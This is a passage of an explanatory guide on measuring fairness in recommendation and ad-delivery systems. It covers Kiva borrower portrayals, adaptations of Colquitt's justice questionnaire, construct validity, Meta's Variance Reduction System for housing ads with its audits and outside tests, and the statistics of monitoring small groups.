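The platform is more responsible for a gap when its ranking amplifies lenders' preferences. In 2009 Kiva's main list put popular loans higher, so early lenders' preferences could make other borrowers harder to find. Athey and colleagues simulated a similar policy of promoting photos with features lenders like, such as smiles. More lenders chose a loan, but the Gini coefficient for inequality between borrowers rose from 0.74 to 0.87. Men lost out in particular, because only 33% of them smiled in their photos,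 compared with 77% of women.

In the same simulation, advising all borrowers to smile and avoid sunglasses increased lending and reduced inequality, assuming that three-quarters of those who weren't already following the advice began to do so. This is the better policy by the usual measures, but it asks borrowers to change how they present themselves to suit strangers' tastes, and someone who has just lost a relative may find a request to smile insulting. An indicator that counted smiles would show an improvement even if some borrowers felt insulted.

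Staff can measure respect more directly by checking how the organisation produces each portrayal. Kiva could track these figures for each lending partner:

- **Approval:** the share of borrowers who saw and approved their photo and description before publication.
- **Accuracy:** the share of a random sample of listings in which the borrower confirms the facts about the family, the business and the loan.
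- **Language:** the share of sampled descriptions that two independent reviewers, at least one of them from the borrower's country, consider demeaning.
- **Changes:** the share of borrowers' requests for a new photo or wording that the partner carried out.

If 90% of one partner's borrowers had approved their listings but only 35% of another's had, Kiva would know to talk to the second partner, whatever the funding rates were. Approval indicates respectful treatment only if it is voluntary, and a borrower who needs a loan may agree to any photo.

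A recommender can also be disrespectful in where it places an item, as with the song about a father's death in Larkfield's "So bad it's good" playlist. Reviewers could find such cases by checking a random sample of songs together with their automatic headings, since neither the song nor the heading is offensive alone.

### Whether people read and understand the information

Kiva also proposes measuring the depth and quality of the information it gives lenders. Staff told Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues that they had not resolved how much to include. One employee said Kiva needs to explain how it uses the word "climate", because lenders who see it think first of solar power and farming. The researchers suggest tracking the depth of information together with its effect on engagement. But engagement only measures whether people respond to a page, and they may respond because they have misunderstood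 it.

A better approach is to measure whether lenders receive, open and understand a piece of information. In this example, the information is that lenders can lose their money, and the results are invented.

| Stage | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Provided | Share of listings that state the risk | 98% |
| Opened | Share of lenders who open the section that explains it | 15% |
| Understood | Share of surveyed lenders who know they might not get their money back | 60% |

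A report based only on the first row would look excellent, and one based only on the second would look alarming, although some lenders evidently learn about the risk elsewhere. The third row comes closest to measuring what informational justice requires, and it shows that 40% of lenders don't understand a basic fact about what they are doing.

Real lenders have misunderstood Kiva. Jenq and colleagues quote its co-founder Matt Flannery, who wondered in 2008 why people left repaid money in their accounts: "Maybe they thought it was a donation." The researchers also point out that Kiva gave lenders the impression that their choice decided whether a borrower got money, while the fine print explained that most borrowers already had it. A short quiz could therefore ask lenders whether their money is a loan or a gift, whether they could lose it, and whether the borrower has usually been paid already.

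Suppose 75% of lenders who open the details pass the quiz, but only 57% of the rest do. The details may have taught those lenders something, or careful lenders may be more likely to open them. To find out which, Kiva could show the full text automatically to a random half of new lenders and compare the two halves' scores. Counting words would not help much, since Kiva's 2009 analysis found that the quality of a description affected funding time but its length, on average, did not.

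Recommenders also come with explanations for their recommendations, and staff can test whether these are true. If Larkfield tells a listener a song was recommended "because you like folk", an analyst can remove folk from the listener's history and run the recommender again. If the same song still appears in 45 of 100 such tests, the listener's taste for folk wasn't necessary for those 45 recommendations, and staff should look for other causes, such as a paid placement. Some of the 45 explanations may still be fair, since a listener can have two good reasons to like the same song.

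### Colquitt's questionnaire

Colquitt's 2001 questionnaire is the best-known way to ask people about all four dimensions of justice. People answer its 20 questions on a scale from 1 ("to a very small extent") to 5 ("to a very large extent"). Colquitt took the content from the original theories, so the procedural questions largely follow Leventhal's rules and Thibaut and Walker's idea of control. The middle column below paraphrases one question from each dimension, and the last column adapts it for artists on Larkfield.

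| Dimension | Original question, in brief | Possible version for Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural (7 questions) | Could you express your views during the procedures? | Could you tell Larkfield what you think of how it recommends songs? |
| Distributive (4) | Does your outcome reflect the effort you put in? | Does the audience Larkfield gives you reflect the effort you put into your music? |
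| Interpersonal (4) | Has the decision-maker treated you with respect? | Does Larkfield present you and your music with respect? |
| Informational (5) | Has the decision-maker explained the procedures thoroughly? | Has Larkfield explained thoroughly how it chooses songs? |

Colquitt tested the questionnaire in two studies, one with university students and one with employees of a car parts company. He then used confirmatory factor analysis, a statistical method for checking whether questions group together as a theory predicts. If respect and explanation are separate dimensions, a person's answers to the four questions about respect should resemble each other more than they resemble the answers about explanation. A version of the theory with four dimensions fitted the answers better than versions with two or three.

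The scores also predicted outcomes that a measure of justice should predict, such as how people evaluated their leader and whether they complied with rules. Together, these results are good evidence of construct validity for students and employees, but that evidence may not apply if an organisation changes the wording.

### What changes when the decision-maker is software

The original interpersonal questions are about a particular person, such as a supervisor. If a survey asks a Kiva borrower whether "Kiva" was polite, she may think of the local loan officer, the only person she has dealt with. The average score could then rise because a partner hired friendlier staff. Separate questions about the loan officer, the listing and any messages from the platform would be clearer.

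Rewording the procedural questions creates a different problem, because artists may not know the answers. An employee may have a fair idea of whether a supervisor applies the rules consistently, since colleagues discuss it. An artist usually can't see how Larkfield ranks anyone else's songs, so if the survey requires an answer, she will probably base it on how well her own songs are doing. A "don't know" option would help, and staff would learn from a high share of those answers that artists can't see how the system works.

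The four distributive questions are based on the idea that a fair outcome matches a person's effort, contribution or performance. This suits a pay rise, but Kiva's mission is to help people who lack access to finance. A borrower with a new business and few results so far might give low scores on all four questions, even if Kiva had done what it promised. An organisation that distributes by need has to write new questions about need, which the published validation doesn't cover.

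Before using an adapted questionnaire, staff should therefore:

1. Ask 10 to 20 people to explain in their own words what each question means and whom they had in mind.
2. Give the revised questions to a few hundred people and repeat the factor analysis.
3. Check the scores against events on record, such as whether people who received an explanation score higher on the informational questions.
4. Keep the wording fixed afterwards, or mark a break in the series when it changes.

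If answers about respect and explanation are perfectly correlated, people aren't distinguishing between them, and staff should report one score instead of two.

### Questions that miss injustice

Even the original questionnaire asks only how far people followed the rules of justice, so it can miss how far they broke them. Someone who answers "to a very small extent" when asked about politeness may have been treated with indifference or insulted. Colquitt, Long and colleagues addressed this in *Adding the “In” to Justice* by writing an opposite for each question, such as pairing a question about politeness with one about rudeness.

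They first interviewed 50 business students twice, a month apart, about how they react to just and unjust supervisors. The two kinds of supervisor prompted partly different kinds of reaction. The students mentioned hostility 62 times when discussing injustice and never when discussing justice. They mentioned distraction from work 155 times when discussing injustice and 6 times when discussing justice. But they mentioned self-esteem more often when discussing justice (45 times, compared with 14).

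The researchers then surveyed 143 employees and their supervisors over about two months. Adding the questions about injustice significantly improved the prediction of 7 of the 12 outcomes. For example, the model explained 35% of the variation in hostility, up from 29%, and 20% of the variation in harmful behaviour at work, up from 15%. Predictions of job performance didn't improve. The gains were modest, but largest for the reactions an organisation would most want to know about.

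Violations also tend to be rare, which makes averages misleading. On a scale from 1 to 7, the employees' average score for disrespectful treatment was only 1.62. Suppose 960 of 1,000 artists rate Larkfield 1 for insulting treatment and 40 rate it 7. The average is 1.24, which looks almost perfect, so staff should also report that 4% of artists felt badly insulted.

Doubling the questionnaire to 40 questions would put many people off. For a quarterly survey, one question about good treatment and one about bad treatment in each dimension is probably a reasonable compromise. "Has Larkfield ever presented you or your music in a way you found insulting?" is also easier to answer than a question about respect in general, and an artist who says yes can describe what happened.

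### What affects how fair an algorithm seems

*Perceived algorithmic fairness* (Ochmann, Michels and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the four dimensions apply when software makes the decision, using hiring as the setting. The researchers invited people on a survey website to apply for well-paid places in future market studies, with an algorithm involved in the selection. They divided the 801 participants into eight groups, varying how transparent the algorithm was and how human it seemed.

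All four dimensions contributed to how fair people thought the algorithm was, which supports using the theory outside human relationships. Transparency and human-like design mainly affected interpersonal and informational justice. An organisation that adds an explanation should therefore look for a change in the informational score first. If it asks only "Is the system fair?", it may miss the effect or mistake a better explanation for a better procedure.

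The result for human-like design also suggests that if a platform gave its recommender a friendly name and a face, people might feel that it treated them more respectfully, even if nothing else about their treatment had changed. Staff should therefore note such redesigns next to the survey results.

Explanations don't always make people happier, because they can show that a result is unfair. In Lee and colleagues' snack experiment, people's average rating of their own share fell slightly after the explanation. If perceived fairness drops after a platform starts to explain its ranking, the drop may mean that people have understood the ranking, and the platform should not respond by withdrawing the explanation.

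In the studies Ochmann and colleagues reviewed, people sometimes considered human decision-makers fairer than algorithms, sometimes considered algorithms fairer, and sometimes saw no difference. These findings probably conflict partly because researchers often measured only one or two dimensions of perceived fairness. People's fairness ratings can also have little to do with how well an algorithm performs, so a high rating isn't evidence that the algorithm is accurate or unbiased.

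Most of this research involves a single decision that people know about, such as a rejected application. For recommenders, Elahi, Abdollahpouri and Mansoury (2021), in *Beyond Algorithmic Fairness in Recommender Systems*, propose asking users about the whole experience. Their questions, based on a framework from education, cover how well the system engages different people, how it presents information, and how people can respond. Their examples include a partially sighted student who has to adjust his browser before he can read the reviews in an online shop, and a vegetarian who can't tell a food app to stop suggesting meat.

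The proposal is still untested, but it covers whether people can read and use the page, which Colquitt's questions leave out. A recommender might suggest equally good products to everyone and still be unfair to people who can't. Few users may have any one disability, so staff would have to report those users' answers separately to notice the problem.

### The limits of surveys

People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Colquitt and colleagues paid their participants, but of the 507 employees who registered, 349 completed the first survey, 245 completed the second, and 143 remained in the final analysis. A platform that emails its providers once, without payment, will probably get answers from a smaller share of them.

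Weighting corrects part of the problem. Suppose 80% of Larkfield's artists have no record company, but they make up only half of the artists who answer the survey. If 50% of them feel fairly treated, compared with 80% of artists with a company, the raw result is 65%. Weighting each group by its real size gives 56%. This figure is accurate only if the artists who answered resemble the others in their group. To check, staff could phone a small random sample of artists who didn't answer and contact some who have left the platform.

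Some people don't know that an algorithm makes the recommendations they are asked to judge. A listener may think an editor picked every song, and an artist may blame the public for a small audience. Staff can begin a survey by asking who or what people think decides the order of recommendations, then report results separately for those who know an algorithm does. Explaining the system at the start is riskier because the explanation can change people's opinions. Staff can measure that effect by explaining the system to a random half of the respondents.

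People also tend to judge a system by what they got from it. Suppose 80% of borrowers whose loans were filled say they were treated fairly, compared with 30% of those whose loans weren't. If 90% of the borrowers surveyed one year had their loans filled, 75% of all respondents will say they were treated fairly. If 70% had their loans filled the next year, that figure will drop to 65%, even though opinions within each group haven't changed.

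Staff should therefore publish the two groups' figures separately. In this example the separate figures would stay at 80% and 30%, and the problem would appear in the funding rate instead. The separation isn't perfect, because people whose loans barely filled may feel differently from those whose loans filled in an hour.

Comparisons between countries are especially difficult because people in some places avoid the ends of a rating scale or hesitate to criticise an organisation, and "respect" may not have an exact translation. Local speakers should translate the questions, and other translators should translate them back to reveal changes in meaning.

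Staff can also ask everyone to rate the same short story about a fictional borrower. Suppose borrowers in country A give their own treatment 6 out of 7 on average and give the story 5, while borrowers in country B give 5 and 3.5. Country A has the higher score, but borrowers in country B rate their own treatment further above the story. This only roughly corrects for differences in how people use the scale, because they may understand the story differently too. Comparing each country with its own earlier results is usually safer.

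Providers who never see the recommender are the hardest people to survey. Many of Kiva's borrowers deal only with a lending partner, so they would be guessing if asked whether the ranking is fair. An interviewer could instead show a borrower her listing, in her own language, and ask whether it is accurate, whether she agreed to the photo and whether she would change anything. The interviewer should not work for the lending partner, because a borrower who may need another loan has good reason to avoid criticizing the partner.

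This would be expensive, but reaching borrowers is possible. Kiva already reports that 90% of them say their quality of life has improved, so someone is already asking them questions. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues suggest working with local partners or community organisations, or letting people contribute remotely in their own time. Even 200 interviews a year would be informative. If Kiva chose the borrowers at random and 40 of the 200 said they had never agreed to their photo, the true share would probably be between 15% and 26%.

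## When does an indicator fail to measure the commitment behind it?

If 40 of 200 surveyed Kiva borrowers say they never agreed to their photo, staff can calculate the margin of error. It is harder to know whether agreeing to a photo is a good sign of respectful treatment. That depends on the indicator's construct validity, or how well it measures the concept it stands for. An indicator with low validity can mislead staff for years, because the figures arrive on time and nobody finds a mistake in the arithmetic.

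### Checking a measure against its concept

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms people blame on unfair software come from a mismatch between a concept and how people measure it. One of their examples is software that picks patients for programmes offering extra help with complex illnesses. The programmes are for the patients with the greatest need for care, but need is hard to measure, so many of the systems predict the cost of each patient's care instead. Patients who have trouble getting care cost less than equally sick patients who get it easily, and in the United States Black patients have this trouble more often. Cost was therefore a poor measure of need, even if the software predicted it very well. Only 18% of the patients whom one system selected were Black.

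A measure also has to be reliable, which means it gives similar results as long as the thing it measures stays the same. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose school district scored him on his students' test results. He got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that much in a year, so the score probably reflected something else. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 paper on using language models as judges, links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity.

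Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven kinds. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), a study of bias in ranking algorithms, condenses these into short questions. The table adapts those questions to Larkfield's indicator for new artists, which is the share whose songs appeared in the top ten of a recommended list for at least 500 listeners in their first 28 days.

| Kind of validity | General question | A check on Larkfield's indicator |
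|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Do the worst months match what staff remember? |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Has an artist been "heard" if the song appeared but nobody played it? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same concept? | Does it rise and fall with new artists' share of exposure? |
| Discriminant | What else might it be measuring? | Does it rise whenever Larkfield gains listeners? |
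| Predictive | Does it predict related things that are not part of the formula? | Do artists who pass 500 listeners go on to gain more followers? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded beliefs about the concept? | Do artists without a record company score lower? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Do staff lose interest in artists who have passed 500? |

The discriminant check reveals a weakness. If Larkfield doubles its audience, more new artists will pass 500 listeners even if their share of listeners' attention has fallen. Staff could fix this by setting the threshold as a percentage of active listeners.

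The convergent check is only as good as the measure the indicator is compared with. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two scores based on arrests will probably agree with each other, although neither captures crimes that never led to an arrest. Similarly, two indicators that Larkfield computes from its log of displayed lists will both miss the artists who never appear in those lists.

No measure passes all seven checks completely, and Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree. An indicator can be good enough to prompt a conversation about the ranking settings but not to decide someone's bonus. Colquitt's questionnaire, for example, has good evidence for its use with employees but much less for its use with borrowers.

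### When people disagree about the concept

Fairness is harder to measure than height because people have different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. Jacobs and Wallach call it an essentially contested construct. They argue that many apparently technical disputes about fairness formulas are really about values.

Their best-known example is COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Journalists showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups, since equal shares of the people labelled high risk went on to reoffend. Both claims can be true at once, as these invented figures show:

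| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Later arrested again | 60 | 30 |
| Labelled high risk | 60 | 20 |
| Of those labelled high risk, later arrested again | 45 (75%) | 15 (75%) |
| Of those not arrested again, labelled high risk | 15 of 40 (38%) | 5 of 70 (7%) |

A high-risk label is right 75% of the time in each group, but harmless people in group A are about five times as likely to get one. When the groups have different rates of arrest, a system like COMPAS cannot equalise both the label's accuracy and harmless people's chance of getting it. People have to decide whether a score should mean the same thing for everyone or whether its mistakes should fall equally on both groups, and more data would not settle that. Jacobs and Wallach object to presenting this choice as mathematics because doing so shuts out the people the choice affects most.

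An organisation can write down which idea of fairness an indicator is meant to measure before choosing a formula. Critics can then say whether they reject that idea or only the way the organisation measures it. This distinction helps in judging Meta's measure for housing advertisements, the most thoroughly documented fairness measure that a large platform has used.

### How Meta measures who sees housing advertisements

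In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, for discrimination in housing advertising. The complaint alleged that the algorithms that determined who received housing ads relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race and sex (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*). It was the department's first case against algorithmic bias under that law. Meta settled within days. It denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022) but paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in who received housing ads.

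Advertisement delivery differs from ordinary recommendation because advertisers pay to be seen, but Meta personalises ads in a similar way, by predicting how each user will respond. Whenever there is space for an ad, the ads aimed at that user compete in an auction, and Meta ranks them by total value:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. If men have clicked more often on ads similar to a landlord's, they will probably see the landlord's ad more often than women, even if the landlord asked Meta to show it to everybody. Meta (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity could affect how ads reach different groups even when advertisers cannot target by gender, age or zip code.

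Meta launched its remedy, the Variance Reduction System, in January 2023. The system starts from the eligible audience, the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. For each demographic group, it compares two shares of impressions, where an impression is one showing of an ad to one user:

eligible ratio = impressions of all ads shown to eligible users in the group ÷ impressions of all ads shown to all eligible users, over the past 30 days

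delivery ratio = impressions of this ad shown to the group ÷ all impressions of this ad

The variance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring whether each is positive or negative:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Variance here means roughly the smallest share of an ad's impressions that would have to move between groups for the two ratios to match, not the variance used in statistics. Suppose the eligible ratio is 0.5 for both men and women, and an ad gets 800 impressions among men and 200 among women. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.8| + |0.5 − 0.2|) = 0.3, or 30%, and moving 300 of the 1,000 impressions from men to women would bring it to zero. Meta calculates one variance for gender and another for estimated race, which has four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other.

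Meta repeatedly measures an ad's variance while the ad is running. A machine learning model then raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users, which changes the ad's chance of winning the auction. The model receives the latest variance figures and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or gender.

### Targets and outside reviews

The settlement didn't require zero variance for every ad. It set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is no higher than 10% or 5%. Meta had to report its results every four months to Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid and the Justice Department accepted. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) reviewed the first period, from January to April 2023, when the targets were lower. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covered May to August 2024, under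 the full targets. These are the figures for ads with 1,000 or more impressions:

| Requirement | Target, early 2023 | Result | Target, mid-2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender variance within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender variance within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race variance within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race variance within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

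Meta also met the slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse recalculated every percentage and got the same figures as Meta.

That agreement is good evidence that Meta applied the formula correctly, but weaker evidence that the counts were right, because Guidehouse worked from totals Meta supplied for each ad. Guidehouse also ran invented users and ads through Meta's process, which tested the software but not the live data. Neither review shows what coverage would have been without the system, so the table cannot show how much the system changed coverage.

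### The case for the system

Government lawyers got an unusual fairness commitment from Meta, one precise enough for a court to enforce. In January 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, said it had concluded that the system would "substantially reduce" the variances. The system would cover all housing ads on Meta's platforms, and the court could settle disputes about what information Meta had to provide. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, said earlier negotiations had failed to make Facebook accountable for algorithmic bias. He told ProPublica that the settlement showed the obstacle had been a lack of will, not feasibility.

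Part of Meta's argument was that it could not wait for consensus on fairness in advertising, even though approaches were still evolving. Austin (2023) wrote this in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* as the company's vice president of civil rights. Meta also extended the system to US employment and credit ads, which the settlement did not require.

Austin describes the aim as making the audience that sees an ad more closely reflect the eligible audience, and variance measures that fairly directly. But people care about housing ads because someone who never hears about a flat can't rent it. If the commitment is to equal access to housing opportunities, low variance is much weaker evidence that Meta has kept it.

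### What low variance can hide

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows how Meta could meet the settlement's terms without giving anyone better access. If Meta cut the men's impressions to 200 for the ad with 800 impressions among men and 200 among women, the variance would fall from 30% to zero. Women would gain nothing, and the landlord would lose 600 chances to find a tenant.

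Imana and colleagues call this levelling down. Whether it counts as an improvement depends partly on values. Someone who objects to unequal treatment as such might accept it, while someone who wants more women to hear about flats would not. Reporting each group's number of impressions alongside the variance would at least show which kind of change occurred.

The variance also counts impressions rather than people, which is harder to defend under either view. In an extreme case, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a gender variance of zero if the eligible audience is split equally between men and women. Imana and colleagues recommend basing the variance on the number of separate accounts an ad reached, which Meta already reports to advertisers.

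The eligible ratio has a similar problem because it also counts impressions. Suppose an audience contains 500 men and 500 women, but in the past month the men saw 60 ads each and the women 40. The eligible ratio for men is 30,000 ÷ 50,000, or 0.6. If men receive 60% of a new ad's impressions, its variance is zero, although half of the eligible people are women. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for lawyers and enforcement agencies, Ebadolahi (2025) says the goal should not depend on how a platform delivered ads in the past. One argument for Meta's version is that people who spend more time on Facebook have more opportunities to see any ad. But anything that has made one group see fewer ads also lowers that group's eligible ratio, which is the standard for judging later ads.

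Ebadolahi also points out that Meta's system does not cover combinations of characteristics. Suppose an audience has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, all equally active. If an ad goes only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, half of its impressions go to each gender and half to each race. Both variances are zero, even though no Black woman has seen the ad. The system has no variance measure for disability or national origin, which the original complaint also mentioned.

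### Why coverage can exclude most of the audience

The coverage targets give each ad the same weight, no matter how many people it could reach. Suppose Meta runs 100 housing ads. Ninety-two have 1,000 impressions each and comply with the 10% limit, while the other eight have 1,000,000 each and don't comply. Coverage is 92%, just above the target for gender, but the compliant ads account for 92,000 of 8,092,000 impressions, or about 1%.

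Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter using about 32,900 political ads that ran in the United States in 2024 and received 1.3 billion impressions in total. They assumed that impressions are spread across housing ads in much the same way. The 10% limit for race allows 19% of ads to fail. If those were the ads with the most impressions, they would account for 79% of all impressions, compared with 19% if Meta left out ads at random. At the 5% limit, the 39% of ads that can fail could account for 90% of impressions.

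This is a loophole, but nobody has shown that Meta used it, and Guidehouse's figures are weak evidence that it didn't. In mid-2024, 95.1% of ads with at least 1,000 impressions met the 10% limit for gender, compared with 93.7% of all ads with at least 300 impressions. But an ad with 1,000 impressions is still small, so the comparison reveals little about the very largest ads.

Guidehouse received the number of impressions for every ad, so it could have checked for selective application by comparing the sizes of the ads that passed and failed. Imana and colleagues recommend that check, along with separate coverage targets for small and large campaigns. Publishing the share of impressions that belong to compliant ads would be simpler. In the example above, a reader would see that 92% of ads comply but receive only 1% of impressions, and would know to ask about the eight big ads.

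### Estimating people's race

Meta uses the gender that users report but doesn't record their race. To calculate the race variance, it uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses census data to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group from their surname and the make-up of their postal area. Meta assigns people to a group when the probability passes 50%. A higher threshold would make the assignments more accurate but leave more people unassigned. Guidehouse found that variance and coverage were sensitive to the threshold, but accepted 50% as common practice.

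Errors in these estimates of race can make an ad look fairer than it is. Suppose an audience is half Black and half white, and 65% of an ad's impressions go to Black users, so the true variance is 15%. If the method misclassifies 20% of each group as the other (an invented rate), the measured eligible ratio is still 50%, but the measured delivery ratio for Black users is 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59. The variance appears to be 9%, so an ad that should fail the 10% limit passes. Real error rates may differ between groups, but Imana and colleagues warn that ignoring such errors may lead platforms to underestimate disparities.

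Meta then adds random noise to the counts to keep anyone from working out an individual's estimated race. In its 2023 review, Guidehouse had Meta process the same invented data 30 times. One ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%, although its delivery had not changed. A figure for a single ad can therefore be too unreliable to act on. Coverage varied much less, from 30.1% to 35.0% at the 5% limit, because many of the errors cancelled out across ads.

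The noise also raised the average variance in Guidehouse's test from 5.0% to 6.7%, and lowered coverage at the 5% limit from 54.2% to an average of 32.9%. Variance ignores the direction of a difference, so random errors can make a perfectly balanced ad look unbalanced but never better than balanced. The noise therefore makes Meta's results look worse on average. Errors in estimating race tend to make them look better, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

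Jacobs and Wallach prefer that people report their own race, and warn that inferring it is likely to cause harm even when analysts are careful. Without estimates, however, Meta would have no measure of racial disparities. It could reduce the problem by asking a sample of volunteers for their race, comparing their answers with the estimates, and publishing the error rate for each group.

### Testing the system with real advertisements

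Imana and colleagues also tested the system from the outside. They bought pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. None of the ads were for housing, because Meta might have rejected an unlabelled housing ad. The researchers expected Meta to show an ad for a hair product mostly to Black women and an ad for golf mostly to white men. The other ads were for two universities, insurance and a financial product.

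Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The researchers built their audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports their region. So for the tests of race, the researchers chose only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others. With six ads, two characteristics and three separate audiences for each, they had 36 pairs to compare.

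The system reduced variance. For race, variance was above 10% for all 18 ads without the system. With it, all 18 were below 10%, and 15 of those were below 5%. For gender, there was less variance to reduce, since 15 of the 18 ads were already below 5% without the system.

But with the system on, the ads also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. The researchers looked for levelling down in the six comparisons for the hair product. In four, fewer people in both groups saw the ad. In a fifth, far fewer people in one group saw it, with no corresponding gain in the other.

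These are small tests in one state, and the two ads in each pair went to different audiences so that they wouldn't compete. The housing label may also affect delivery in ways unrelated to the system. Outsiders cannot see the eligible ratio, so the researchers estimated it from the average results of the ads with the system on, which would tend to make those ads look close to the standard whatever the true ratio was. But the estimate of 42% Black and 45% male was close to the 43% and 45% found in a separate check of how many people on each list Meta had matched to accounts. The finding that variance fell is therefore fairly solid, and the losses in reach and cost don't depend on the estimate.

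The researchers then tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among four campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the four campaigns together reached more people in each group and cost less per person.

Imana and colleagues don't offer this as a finished solution. Equal spending doesn't guarantee equal audiences, because one group may cost more to reach. Housing advertisers also can't divide the budget themselves, because Meta doesn't let them target by gender. Meta would have to do it for them, using the same race estimates as now. But the result suggests that fewer impressions and higher costs come from how Meta built its system and could be avoided while still balancing delivery.

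### What a target does to an indicator

People who have to reach a target number have a reason to reach it in the easiest way, which may have little to do with the target's original purpose. This is often called Goodhart's law. Jacobs and Wallach describe how American school districts used scores based on students' test results to decide which teachers to keep. Some schools manipulated their scores, and teachers concentrated on the test at the expense of a broader education. Test results may have been a reasonable sign of good teaching, but they became a worse one once jobs depended on them.

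This can happen without anyone cheating. Meta's engineers trained a model to reduce variance, and the settlement had no rule against reducing the total number of impressions. Such a model can learn to show an ad to fewer men because doing so reduces variance.

A threshold also affects which problems a team has reason to fix. Suppose that of 100 housing ads, ten have a variance of 11% and another ten have 40%. Bringing the first ten down to 9% raises coverage at the 10% limit by ten percentage points but lowers average variance by only 0.2 points. Bringing the other ten down to 15% lowers the average by 2.5 points but leaves coverage unchanged. A team with time for only one of these projects would be under pressure to choose the first, even though it reduces average variance less.

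In 2024 Guidehouse found more ads just below the two limits than just above them. This isn't suspicious in itself, because most ads comply and fewer ads have higher variances. A sudden drop at exactly 10% would be a better sign that Meta was aiming only to meet the limit.

Targets can also make a company do things it would otherwise neglect. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad again with employment and credit labels. Meta had adopted the system voluntarily for those categories, with no binding targets. With the housing label, 43–44% of the ad's audience was Black, close to the estimated eligible ratio. With the employment and credit labels, it was 55–60%, not far from the 60–65% for the ad with no label. This was one ad with three audiences, but it suggests that the system did much less where no court was checking the results.

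Court oversight of the settlement's housing targets was due to run until 27 June 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta has kept to them since. Outsiders could find out by repeating the paired ads, which cost $40 a pair and don't require access to Meta's internal data.

An organisation that needs a target can limit the damage by also tracking figures that would get worse if it took the easiest shortcuts. For Meta, these would include the number of people each ad reaches in each group and the cost of reaching them, compared with a small random sample of ads that run without the system. The target would be working as intended if variance fell while reach held steady or rose in both groups. If variance and reach both fell, as they did in most of the hair product tests, staff would know to change the system before treating the coverage figures as a success.

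## What does it take to keep indicators going in a live system?

Meta would notice its system showing ads to fewer people only if staff measured reach the same way every month and could tell a real fall from a chance one. Doing this for years takes some statistics, a record of what has changed, and people with time for the work.

For example, an invented microlending site similar to Kiva lists loans from 40 regions, and one small region adds about 24 loans a week. The indicator is the share of loans that are fully funded within thirty days.

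### Choosing a baseline, a time window and groups

The baseline is the value staff would expect if nothing had changed. Suppose lenders fully funded 85% of the small region's loans over the past year. A full year is a better baseline than the latest quarter because lending may rise and fall with the seasons, and because more loans give a more precise estimate. Twelve weeks of loans (288) would put the region's underlying rate somewhere between 80% and 89%, while a year's 1,248 loans narrow the range to 83–87%.

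Like Meta's eligible ratio, a baseline records what was normal, which may not have been fair. Staff therefore still need to compare the region with other regions.

A short time window can reveal a problem sooner, but it contains fewer loans. The thirty-day funding rate arrives about a month late. For an earlier warning, staff could track the share of loans that fill within four days, if they first check that it predicts the thirty-day rate.

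Dividing the data into more groups leaves less in each. If the site divided its loans by 40 regions, two genders and ten business sectors, it would have 800 groups. With 4,000 new loans a week, each group would average five, too few to show anything. It makes more sense to follow a short list of groups every week, chosen in advance for a stated reason, and check the others once a year.

### How much a small group can show

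In one week, lenders fully fund 18 of the region's 24 loans, or 75%. This is well below 85%, but small numbers vary a lot by chance. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval works well for small groups:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of loans, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 18 of 24 loans, the interval runs from about 55% to 88%. The underlying rate could still be 85%, so one bad week isn't good evidence of a problem.

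If the next three weeks turn out the same, the total will be 72 of 96 loans. That is still 75%, but the interval narrows to about 65–83%. The interval no longer includes 85%, so the rate has probably fallen.

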